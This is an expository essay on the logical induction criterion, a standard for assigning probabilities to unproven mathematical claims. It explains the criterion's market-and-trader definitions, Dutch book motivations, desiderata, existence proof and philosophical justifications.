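# The logical induction criterion as a definition of good reasoning about unproven mathematical claims

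## Uncertainty about unproven claims, and what good reasoning about them should look like

The logical induction criterion is a proposed standard for how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Statisticians and philosophers have known since at least 1950 that probability theory, the usual account of rational uncertainty, does not account for doubt about mathematics, although everyone who calculates has such doubt. It is usually called logical uncertainty, and it concerns claims that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not had the resources to work out.

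### Coins and digits

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the idea with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output. The output may depend on an input set by a coin toss that the observer did not see. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never calculated.

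Doubt about the coin is empirical, because the observer has to look to learn how it landed. Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for revising beliefs in light of the evidence. Doubt about the digit is logical, since the observer can remove it by doing the calculation, without any new information about the world. Most practical problems involve both kinds of doubt, as people are usually unsure both what the facts are and what follows from them.

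A reasoner can hold quite precise opinions about a claim that has not been proved or disproved. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an explanation written for mathematicians, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random. Yuan's other example is a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. A sensible first guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly one in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

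Opinions about famous conjectures are harder to quantify. *Logical Induction* gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians in 2016 had "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs lie only 2 apart. It is unclear how much they should have raised it. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gave an example from topology. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and found support for other parts of the broader one. Thurston's work had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet experts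 came to believe it. That looks like good reasoning, and an account of logical uncertainty should explain why.

### Proofs and programs

A theory is a set of axioms, written as sentences in a formal language. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. The only rule needed here is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A clerk or a program can check a proof line by line without understanding it. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA proves that 1+1=2. It also proves the correct value of any given digit of pi, because a finite calculation is enough to find the digit, and every step of a finite calculation can be proved in PA.

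A search for PA proofs cannot settle every sentence, however long it runs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA proves only truths about the whole numbers, there are sentences it can neither prove nor refute. These sentences are called independent of PA, and one of them states that PA is free of contradictions.

A task is computable if some program completes it correctly, in finitely many steps, for every input. Deciding whether a sentence is a theorem of PA is not computable. A program can list the theorems by generating every possible proof in turn and printing the last line of each, but a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never, and no program can tell which in every case. So a reasoner who forms no opinion about a sentence until a proof arrives may wait forever.

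Computable tasks can still take extremely long, so computer scientists also classify programs by how their running time grows. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30, which is the number of rows in a full truth table for a sentence built from 100 simpler claims. By convention, "efficient" means polynomial time. The convention is crude, since a program that takes n^50 steps also qualifies, but Garrabrant and colleagues adopt it.

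### Why the laws of probability leave no room for it

Under the standard axioms, no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A and not-B exclude each other in that case, so the probability that one or the other holds is Pr(A) + Pr(not-B), which equals Pr(A) + 1 − Pr(B). This cannot exceed 1, so Pr(A) cannot exceed Pr(B).

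Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, arithmetic proves it, and so also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ", because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. By the rule just derived, Pr(φ) must be at least the probability that 1+1=2, which is 1 for anyone who accepts arithmetic. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that Pr(φ) must be 0. Either way, the rule excludes the sensible-looking answer of 10%.

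The axioms therefore assume logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Yuan calls a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and treats logically equivalent claims alike, and observes that coherent beliefs can change only when the reasoner learns something it had given a probability below 1. A coherent reasoner is already certain of the result of any calculation, so it cannot learn anything by calculating.

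### The Dutch book argument

A well-known argument supports these axioms, which is a problem for the response that they are too strong and everyone should drop them. Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who believes a claim to degree q should find it acceptable to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If that person's degrees of belief break the axioms, a clever bettor can put together a set of such bets, called a Dutch book, on which the person loses whatever happens. Being open to a Dutch book is a defect, so degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms.

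In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. The person pays $1.02 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the claim is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person is certain to lose two cents. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose beliefs obey the probability axioms. The argument for obeying the axioms needs this converse, because avoiding sure losses would be no reason to obey them if every possible set of beliefs led to such losses.

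The same reasoning gives an odd result when applied to the digit of pi. A reasoner prices φ at 10 cents, and a bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a ticket from the reasoner for 10 cents and collects a dollar. Otherwise, the bookie sells the reasoner a worthless ticket for 10 cents. The loss counts as guaranteed because the digit is the same in every logically possible situation. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) points out that the bookie needs only logical and mathematical skill, and need not know more than the victim about matters of fact. To be safe from every such bookie, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient.

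A person who is exposed in this way does not seem irrational. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone with no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth has better grounds for a confidence of one half than for certainty, even though one half guarantees a loss and a blind guess of 1 might not. The loss is also unlikely to occur in practice when the book depends on a very complicated logical truth that no actual opponent is likely to know. And avoiding the loss can take more effort than it is worth. Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), used an example from the statistician Leonard Savage in which a person is made to bet on a remote digit of pi. That person could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize.

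### Attempts to weaken the argument

Hacking's remedy was to replace logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. In this sense of knowledge, a person may know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because they have never put the two together. Hacking restricted the Dutch book argument to match, so that a proper opponent may know no more than the agent does about either logic or facts.

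Eells agreed with the aim but thought the result "much too weak". If the bookie may know only what the agent knows, the bookie cannot exploit an inconsistency the agent has not noticed. Rationality then requires only that agents not be aware of any incoherence in their own beliefs, and a careless enough reasoner easily meets that standard.

Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's proposal, which required agents to be omniscient about truth-functional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and nothing beyond it. Garber's agent has to be certain of every truth of that logic, including some that are extremely complex. Yet the same agent may doubt the obvious claim "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because it contains a quantifier. Eells concluded that what a rational agent must notice and what it may miss ought to depend on how complex the logical facts are, and that perhaps rationality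 should even come in degrees, according to where the line falls for a given agent. Eells did not try to construct the measure of complexity that this would need.

Recognising a Dutch book can itself be hard, which is a more technical reason to expect complexity to matter. A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, showed this with an example. Take n claims, each of the form "p and not-q and r", and offer a ticket on each that costs $1 and pays $(n+1) if the claim is true. A person who buys all the tickets spends $n and makes a profit if at least one claim is true. The purchase is therefore a guaranteed win exactly when it is a logical truth that at least one claim is true, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking that in general. A bookie with limited computing power will therefore miss many Dutch books.

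Garrabrant and colleagues base their proposal on a limit to the bookie's computing power, whereas Hacking had limited the bookie's knowledge. No betting strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time should be able to win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. They also criticised earlier attempts to relax the axioms for leaving the original question open. A rule that lets φ be less probable than 1+1=2 until someone proves the connection does not determine what probability φ should have in the meantime.

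### Seventeen things to want

In 2016, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, it was not clear what would count as a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. There was no accepted test for one, so researchers had resorted to listing desiderata, informally stated properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, and looking for connections and conflicts among them. These intuitions concern an ideal reasoner. Yuan, replying to a reader, distinguished how human mathematicians actually weigh conjectures, which is probably a question for cognitive science, from how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to weigh them.

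*Logical Induction* collects seventeen desiderata from the literature. The verdicts in the table come from the paper itself and apply to its algorithm for satisfying the logical induction criterion.

| | Desideratum | What it asks of the reasoner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce the probabilities and refine them over time | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs it would approach with endless time obey logic and the laws of probability | Met |
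| 3 | Approximate coherence | Claims known to exclude each other get probabilities adding up to no more than 1, even before it can settle either | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking better information, it goes by how often similar claims are true: about 10% for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" | Met |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims it puts at 30%, about 30% turn out true | Met |
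| 6 | Non-dogmatism | It does not settle on certainty without a proof or disproof | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets a probability above zero as a whole, even if the axioms are infinite in number | Met |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, it predicts sequences of data about as well as Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no program can run | Met |
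| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | It has conditional probabilities ("how likely is A, given B?") that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Met |
| 10 | Introspection | If it knows something, it knows that it knows it | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | It expects its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Met |
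| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | As it checks more and more cases of "for every x, …", on the way to all of them, its confidence in the general claim approaches certainty | Not met |
| 14 | Efficiency | It runs fast enough to be of practical use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | It can direct its thinking to the claims that matter for a decision, and wastes no computation on them | Not met |
| 16 | Answers counterpossible questions | It has sensible things to say about what would follow if a proved theorem were false | Unclear |
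| 17 | Use of old evidence | A newly invented theory gains support from facts already known that it explains | Unclear |

Some desiderata that look nearly identical are distinct. For example, a reasoner could have coherent beliefs in the limit and still assign 100% probability both to the claim that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1, correcting itself only when it finishes running the program. Desideratum 3 is meant to exclude that sort of behaviour. Other desiderata are questionable as ideals. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure about introspection, since a good reasoner might know some things without knowing that it knows them, and it is hard to say how many levels of such self-knowledge to require. No reasoner can satisfy the whole list, because desiderata 1, 2 and 13 cannot all be met together.

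The score of twelve out of seventeen is not very informative, because the same five people chose the list, worded it and marked it. A shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), includes only the twelve properties that their method satisfies. Meeting a property can also mean rather little in practice if it holds only in the long run, or with errors that shrink slowly. The authors concede that there is ample room for disagreement about such cases.

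The logical relationship among the twelve properties is better evidence. The algorithm's designers aimed only at 1 and 12, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and proved that formal versions of the other ten follow. Several of those ten had been proposed decades earlier by people with no stake in this approach, and calibration as an ideal is centuries old. The ten would not count as evidence if the designers had written them into the criterion one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with probability theory, which also owes part of its standing to the number of good properties that follow from the single requirement of resisting Dutch books.

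### What a definition has to do

If the criterion defines good reasoning about unproven claims, it must do more than have attractive consequences. Suppose the definition is that a reasoner is good if and only if it satisfies the criterion. The criterion must then be both necessary and sufficient for good reasoning. A clearly good reasoner that fails the criterion would show that it isn't necessary, and a plainly foolish reasoner that satisfies it would show that it isn't sufficient.

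Earlier proposals differ in whether their conditions are necessary or sufficient for good reasoning. Full coherence is not necessary for anyone with limited time, because a person who assigns 10% probability to a particular value for an uncomputed digit of pi is doing nothing wrong. Hacking's axioms may well be necessary, but Eells argues that they are far from sufficient. Garber's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, because they require certainty about enormous tautologies and allow doubt about trivial truths.

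A definition's usefulness is a separate question from whether it classifies reasoners correctly. A perfectly accurate definition could help nobody, for instance because no computable reasoner satisfies it or because it places no constraint on beliefs at any particular time, while one that misclassifies some cases could still be worth having. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Solomonoff's predictor as the precedent. No program can run it, yet its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning.

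*Logical Induction* presents the criterion as a partial solution that captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under deductive limits, and describes the algorithm that satisfies it as theoretically interesting but impractical. That portion could be a necessary but insufficient condition for good reasoning, or an idealisation that is strictly neither necessary nor sufficient, and the paper does not specify which.

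## The criterion: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Several of these terms are technical, and a few mean something slightly different from what the ordinary words suggest. Whether the criterion is necessary for good reasoning, sufficient for it or neither depends on exactly what it requires.

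### A supply of proofs

A deductive process supplies the reasoner with proven sentences, so the reasoner does not have to find proofs itself. The process is a computable procedure that releases a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n, and each set contains the previous one. In the standard example, Dₙ consists of every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

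The formal definition requires nothing else, not even that the sentences be true. To tie a process to a particular theory, such as PA, one adds the condition that the released sentences eventually rule out exactly those combinations of true and false that the theory rules out.

### A price for every sentence

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% on day n and will buy or sell any number of shares in φ that day at 75 cents each. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Traders deal only with the reasoner.

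This definition allows a market to price both φ and not-φ at 90 cents forever, so only the criterion can make the prices sensible.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner must fill in column n on day n. They require explicit entries because it is otherwise hard to separate what someone knows from what they could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count when the row of ones is long. A reasoner who spots the pattern can program a computer to fill in as many of those cells as time allows. The criterion applies only to the numbers in the cells, so two reasoners who write down the same numbers either both satisfy it or both fail it, however they arrived at those numbers.

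### Plausible worlds

A share in an unproved sentence has no settled value, so the definition uses worlds to value a trader's holdings. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". For instance, a plausible world that makes A true and B false must make "A and B" false.

A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" cannot both be true, but truth tables do not rule this out, because neither sentence is built from the other. On day 1, both are therefore true in some plausible worlds, which remain plausible until the deductive process releases enough sentences to exclude them. A sentence of the form "there is an x such that …" is also a single unit in a truth table, whatever follows the opening words.

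The standard is this lenient so that a program can apply it. No program can decide in general whether a world agrees with everything PA proves. But a trader's holdings involve only finitely many sentences, so a program can list every way of making them true or false and discard the ones that conflict with Dₙ.

Unlike Garber's proposal, the criterion does not require the reasoner to be certain of every tautology. It uses truth tables only to value bets, so the reasoner's own prices may violate them on any given day, at the risk that some trader will profit.

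### Strategies and traders

Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and someone buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The net cost is 60 cents, and the whole transaction can be written as

−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

We find the transaction's value in a given world by replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. If φ is true and ψ is false, the transaction is worth $2.40. If φ is false and ψ is true, it is worth −$2.60. Every transaction is worth zero at the market's own prices, so a trader can come out ahead only if the truth differs from those prices.

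A trading strategy for day n has formulas in place of the fixed numbers 3 and −2. The formulas take in the prices of any sentences on any days up to and including day n. They can use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a restricted kind of division that never divides by zero. One example from Garrabrant and colleagues is

max(0, price of φ on day 6 − price of ψ on day 7),

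which comes to 0.3 if the two prices are 50 and 20 cents, and to 0 if ψ is the dearer.

Another of their examples exploits the fact that φ and not-not-φ are always true or false together. The strategy buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, in a quantity equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of not-not-φ, earning one cent in every plausible world.

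A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The time limit covers only writing the strategy's formulas. The day's prices go into the formulas afterwards, so a trader can respond to prices that it could not have computed within the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues note in the conference version that the definition does not depend on the choice of polynomial time. They chose it because polynomial-time programs are convenient to combine in proofs. A stricter limit on traders, such as n² steps, would give a weaker criterion that less capable but faster reasoners could satisfy.

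### Exploitation

Add up everything that a trader has bought, sold, paid and received by the end of day n. In each world that is plausible on day n, this total has a definite dollar value. Now collect these values for all days into a single set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a world plausible on day n }.

Tᵢ is the transaction that the trader's strategy produces on day i at the market's prices, and W(…) is the value of the total in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's debt never exceeds some fixed amount on any day in any world plausible on that day, while its net worth has no upper limit across those days and worlds.

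In the simplest example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process releases that sentence on day 11.

| End of day | Total paid | Net worth if "1+1=2" is false | Net worth if "1+1=2" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | no longer plausible | +$5.50 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | no longer plausible | +$500.00 |

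The lowest value in the set is −$5, and there is no highest value, so the trader exploits the market. This is true however long the proof takes. If it came on day one million, the trader's largest debt would be $499,999.50, which is still finite.

If the deductive process never proved or refuted the sentence, the trader's worst case would fall by 50 cents every day. The set would have no lower bound, so the trader would not exploit the market, even though its best case would rise just as fast.

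The reasoner can lose any finite total without being exploited. If it sells one share of a provable sentence for a cent, for example, the buyer gains only 99 cents, which does not count as exploitation.

Exploitation is in one respect easier to achieve than a Dutch book, which guarantees a profit. An exploiting trader must have limited losses in all plausible worlds, but it needs unlimited gains only in some of them, and it might never be certain of any profit.

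### Profit without a payout

In the example of 1+1=2, the trader ends up holding shares in a proved sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example to show that this is not necessary. Let φ and ψ be two sentences independent of PA, and suppose PA proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of shares | Net worth |
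|---|---|---|
| Both false | $0 | −$5 |
| Only φ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Both true | $20 | +$15 |

Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the worlds described in the top row are no longer plausible. From then on, the holding is worth at least $5 net in every plausible world, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved and so neither will ever pay out.

One such purchase does not exploit the market, since the gain can't exceed $15. But if the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, its guaranteed net worth after the proof rises by $5 a day. With the proof on day 11, its largest possible loss is $50, on day 10, and by day 11 it is at least $55 ahead. To avoid exploitation by this trader, the market eventually has to stop offering the two shares together for only 50 cents. The criterion therefore constrains the prices of independent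 sentences too, even though no proof will ever show which prices were right.

According to the LessWrong post *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory obtained constraints of this kind through explicit exchange rules. A trader could give the market-maker equal amounts of S and not-S and receive the same amount in dollars. If S cost 50 cents and not-S cost 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for a dollar. The published version needs no exchange rules, because traders can bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not", and plausible worlds give each combination its proper value.

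### The full statement

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if, for every efficiently computable trader, the set of the trader's net-worth values is unbounded below or bounded above. In such a market, a trader can have a chance of unlimited gains only if it risks unlimited losses. A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor over that process. In slides for a 2016 talk, Garrabrant and colleagues stated the same condition as an implication: if the trader's minimum plausible worth is greater than −∞, then its maximum plausible worth is less than +∞.

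*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. This is correct as long as "risk" and "profit" both refer to net worth in plausible worlds. If profit meant only money paid out on proved sentences, the trader in φ and ψ would make none.

The limit on computing time applies only to the traders. The reasoner's prices must be computable, but computing each day's prices can take any finite amount of time. A logical inductor may therefore use much more computing time than any of the traders that bet against it, and the known method of building one depends on this.

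The criterion also depends on the deductive process being consistent. If the process released both A and not-A, no world would be plausible after that day, and no new values would enter the set. Every market would satisfy the criterion, including one that priced everything at 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the underlying theory is consistent when they derive the properties of logical inductors.

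### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

Traders may use only continuous formulas, so a sufficiently small change in prices produces only a small change in the order. Without this restriction, some traders would be unbeatable.

Consider a trader that buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, so that it trades at every price. This matters in a simpler game studied in *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer. In each round, a forecaster announces a probability for some event, a sceptic bets for or against the event at that price, and a third player, called Reality, then reveals the outcome. The paper discusses a construction, due to Dawid, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 30%, the trader buys for 30 cents, collects a dollar and gains 70 cents. If the forecast is 80%, it sells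 for 80 cents and pays out nothing. The trader gains at least 50 cents in every round, whatever the forecast.

Some sentences of arithmetic describe the reasoner's own prices, so their truth can depend on its forecasts in a way that the digits of pi do not. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents.

A smoothed version of the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and in between orders 50 − 100p shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, so a market that sets this price loses nothing to it.

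Vovk and colleagues proved in three lines that a suitable price always exists when a sceptic bets on one event using one continuous strategy. If the sceptic would buy at some prices and sell at others, continuity guarantees a price in between at which the sceptic does neither, and the forecaster announces that price. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 100%, and a share bought for a dollar cannot make a profit. If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0%, and the sceptic receives nothing for the sale. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows, whatever the outcomes. In their experiments, Vovk and colleagues searched for the price by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times.

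The continuity restriction means, in effect, that traders can read prices only to a finite precision. It is weaker than it may seem, because the zone between buying and selling can be arbitrarily narrow as long as it has some width. Many arguments in *Logical Induction* begin with an easily described trader that switches abruptly between buying and selling, and the full proofs replace it with a continuous trader that does nearly the same thing.

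Another way to deal with abrupt traders is to let the forecaster choose its forecast at random, so that the trader cannot respond to the exact number. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) derives the result for randomised forecasts from the result for continuous betting strategies, by smoothing an arbitrary strategy to make it continuous. Logical induction restricts the traders instead, and its prices are definite numbers.

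### A logical inductor exists

A criterion that no computable reasoner could satisfy would have the same defect as logical omniscience. In their main theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion, by describing a program that produces one.

The program's first problem is to find prices that a single trader cannot profit from, even if it bets on many sentences at once. Any list of prices for those sentences can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowering it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The adjustment is such a map, because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so some list of prices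 stays unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can earn money in any world.

The theorem gives no method for finding the prices, and they may be irrational. The program therefore tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, the trader can never gain more than a dollar in total.

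To handle all efficient traders, the program combines them into one. It can list them by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and treating a program that exceeds its limit as placing no order that day. Some traders on the list would run up unlimited debts, which could cancel the others' gains, so the program gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Whenever an order could put a trader more than b dollars in debt in some plausible world, the program scales the order down until it no longer can. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

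Each trader appears in the combination once for every whole-dollar budget, and the program multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). Trader 5 with a budget of $3, for example, trades at 1/256 of its normal size. These weights shrink so fast that all the traders together can lose at most $2. If trader 5 could win without limit, the combination could too, because 1/256 of an unlimited amount is still unlimited and the other traders could lose at most $2.

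The combination contains infinitely many traders, so the program uses only the first n of them on day n. A trader that joins late misses only a finite number of days, so unlimited winnings remain unlimited. Each day the program works out the combined strategy and then searches for prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. It can do this before setting any prices because the strategy is a formula, which lets it calculate what the traders would order at any prices it tries. The combination never gains more than a dollar in total, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

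### One criterion, many algorithms

This program, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, is only one way to satisfy the criterion. Another program could list the traders in a different order, weight them differently or try the rational prices in a different sequence. It would generally produce different probabilities but would still be a logical inductor, so the criterion does not determine a single correct probability for a conjecture on a given day.

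The theorems about logical inductors do not depend on these choices. A typical proof starts from the assumption that a market lacks some desirable property and constructs an efficient trader that would exploit that market. A logical inductor must therefore have the property, however it computes its prices. LIA also has features that the criterion does not require, such as assigning nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences on any given day.

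## Two arguments that the criterion captures rational belief

Garrabrant and colleagues offer two reasons to think that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. One is a Dutch book argument adapted to reasoners with limited computing power. The other is that many desirable properties follow from this single short condition. *Logical Induction* gives each argument only a few sentences and leaves most of the premises unstated.

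### The argument from exploitation

Spelled out, the Dutch book argument has three premises.

1. A reasoner who gives φ probability p thereby treats p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.
2. If a trader can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount, the reasoner's beliefs are defective.
3. A reasoner with limited computing power has to answer for the defects that an efficient strategy could find, and for no others.

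It follows that a rational reasoner with limited computing power satisfies the criterion. The derivation uses only the first half of premise 3, and the second half allows the reasoner to fall short of logical omniscience. So even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the criterion is necessary for good reasoning. To show that it is also sufficient, the argument would need the further premise that a trader can profit from every kind of flaw in a reasoner's beliefs.

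The classical argument relied on a proof that its axioms keep people safe from Dutch books. This one similarly relies on the proof that logical inductors exist, because a reasoner could not be blamed for being exploitable if every computable market were exploitable.

### From beliefs to prices

The premise about prices comes from the classical argument, which, as *The Material Theory of Induction* describes it, begins by asserting that an agent's beliefs must show in the bets it accepts or refuses. But people who dislike gambling, or who would mind losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning $100, turn down bets they consider fair. The reasoner behind a market is in an even stranger position because it must sell any number of shares at its listed price, whereas most people would raise the price if a stranger tried to buy a thousand shares in a claim about one digit of pi.

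In the conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability both as a degree of belief and as "a stance with respect to which bets are desirable or not". A reasoner can take such a stance without ever trading, so losing money only reveals a fault the reasoner already had. For Ramsey, the fault was valuing the same options differently depending on how they are described. A reasoner whose prices for φ and not-not-φ differ enough for a trader to profit has this fault, since the two tickets pay out in the same circumstances.

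Another option is an argument from accuracy, due to James Joyce, which doesn't involve bets. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets it out alongside the Dutch book argument, without endorsing the latter. On Joyce's approach, beliefs are irrational if some alternative set of beliefs is more accurate in every possible world. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between the degrees of belief and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The person in the earlier example, who believes a claim and its negation to degree 0.51 each, scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whether the claim is true or false. Believing both to degree 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 in either case, which is lower and so more accurate. For a broad class of such measures, the beliefs that fail this test are exactly the ones open to a Dutch book.

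Part of the logical induction criterion can also be put in terms of accuracy. Suppose that each day a rival forecaster gives some sentence probability q while the market prices it at p, and that a trader buys q − p shares, or sells if the number is negative. If x is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the trader's profit is

(q − p)(x − p) = ½[(x − p)² − (x − q)²] + ½(q − p)².

The square brackets contain the market's squared error minus the rival's, so the trader's total profit is at least half the rival's lead in accuracy. If the rival's forecasts are efficiently computable, its lead can grow without limit, and it never falls more than a fixed amount behind in any plausible world, then the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore has no such rival, which is a merit even if betting is irrelevant to belief. But this argument covers only one kind of trader,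 and *Logical Induction* contains no accuracy argument for the whole criterion.

### Why the profit has to be unlimited

A trader can be a program with the 87,653rd digit of pi written into it. If the market prices the correct claim about that digit at 10 cents, the trader can buy a share and gain 90 cents when the proof appears. For every provable sentence, some efficient trader has it written in. If any such gain counted as a defect, the reasoner would have to price every provable sentence at $1 from the first day, which would be logical omniscience again.

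A program can hold only finitely many facts in this way, and it can earn only a limited amount from them before they are proved. To earn an unlimited amount, a trader needs a method that keeps working, and a reasoner that keeps losing to the same method has had ample opportunity to learn it.

This makes exploitation a broader fault than the one Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind. Suppose a market prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for every n, forever. Those prices need not contradict each other, and a bookie who knew nothing about the digits could not make a Dutch book from them. But a trader can keep selling the tickets and gain about 10 cents on each, on average, as long as one digit in ten continues to be a 7. Failing to learn from experience therefore also violates the criterion. That seems right, but the classical argument doesn't support it, because a person can have coherent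 beliefs and still learn badly.

The definition is also broader than the intuition behind premise 2. When a market underprices 1+1=2, the trader's profit is certain. But under the definition, a trader also exploits a market if its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are limited, even if it never makes those gains. In that case, it is much less obvious that the reasoner has made a mistake. A bookmaker who sells tickets at long odds offers buyers large possible gains for small stakes, which doesn't by itself show that the bookmaker's probabilities are wrong.

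### What a limited reasoner has to answer for

Hacking limited the bookie's knowledge, and Eells replied that a reasoner would then be rational as long as it failed to notice its own incoherence. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, endorse the reply and add that the reasoner in Hacking's model shows no sign of logical competence. Limiting the bookie's computing power instead avoids Eells's objection, because an efficient trader can exploit a pattern whether or not the reasoner has noticed it.

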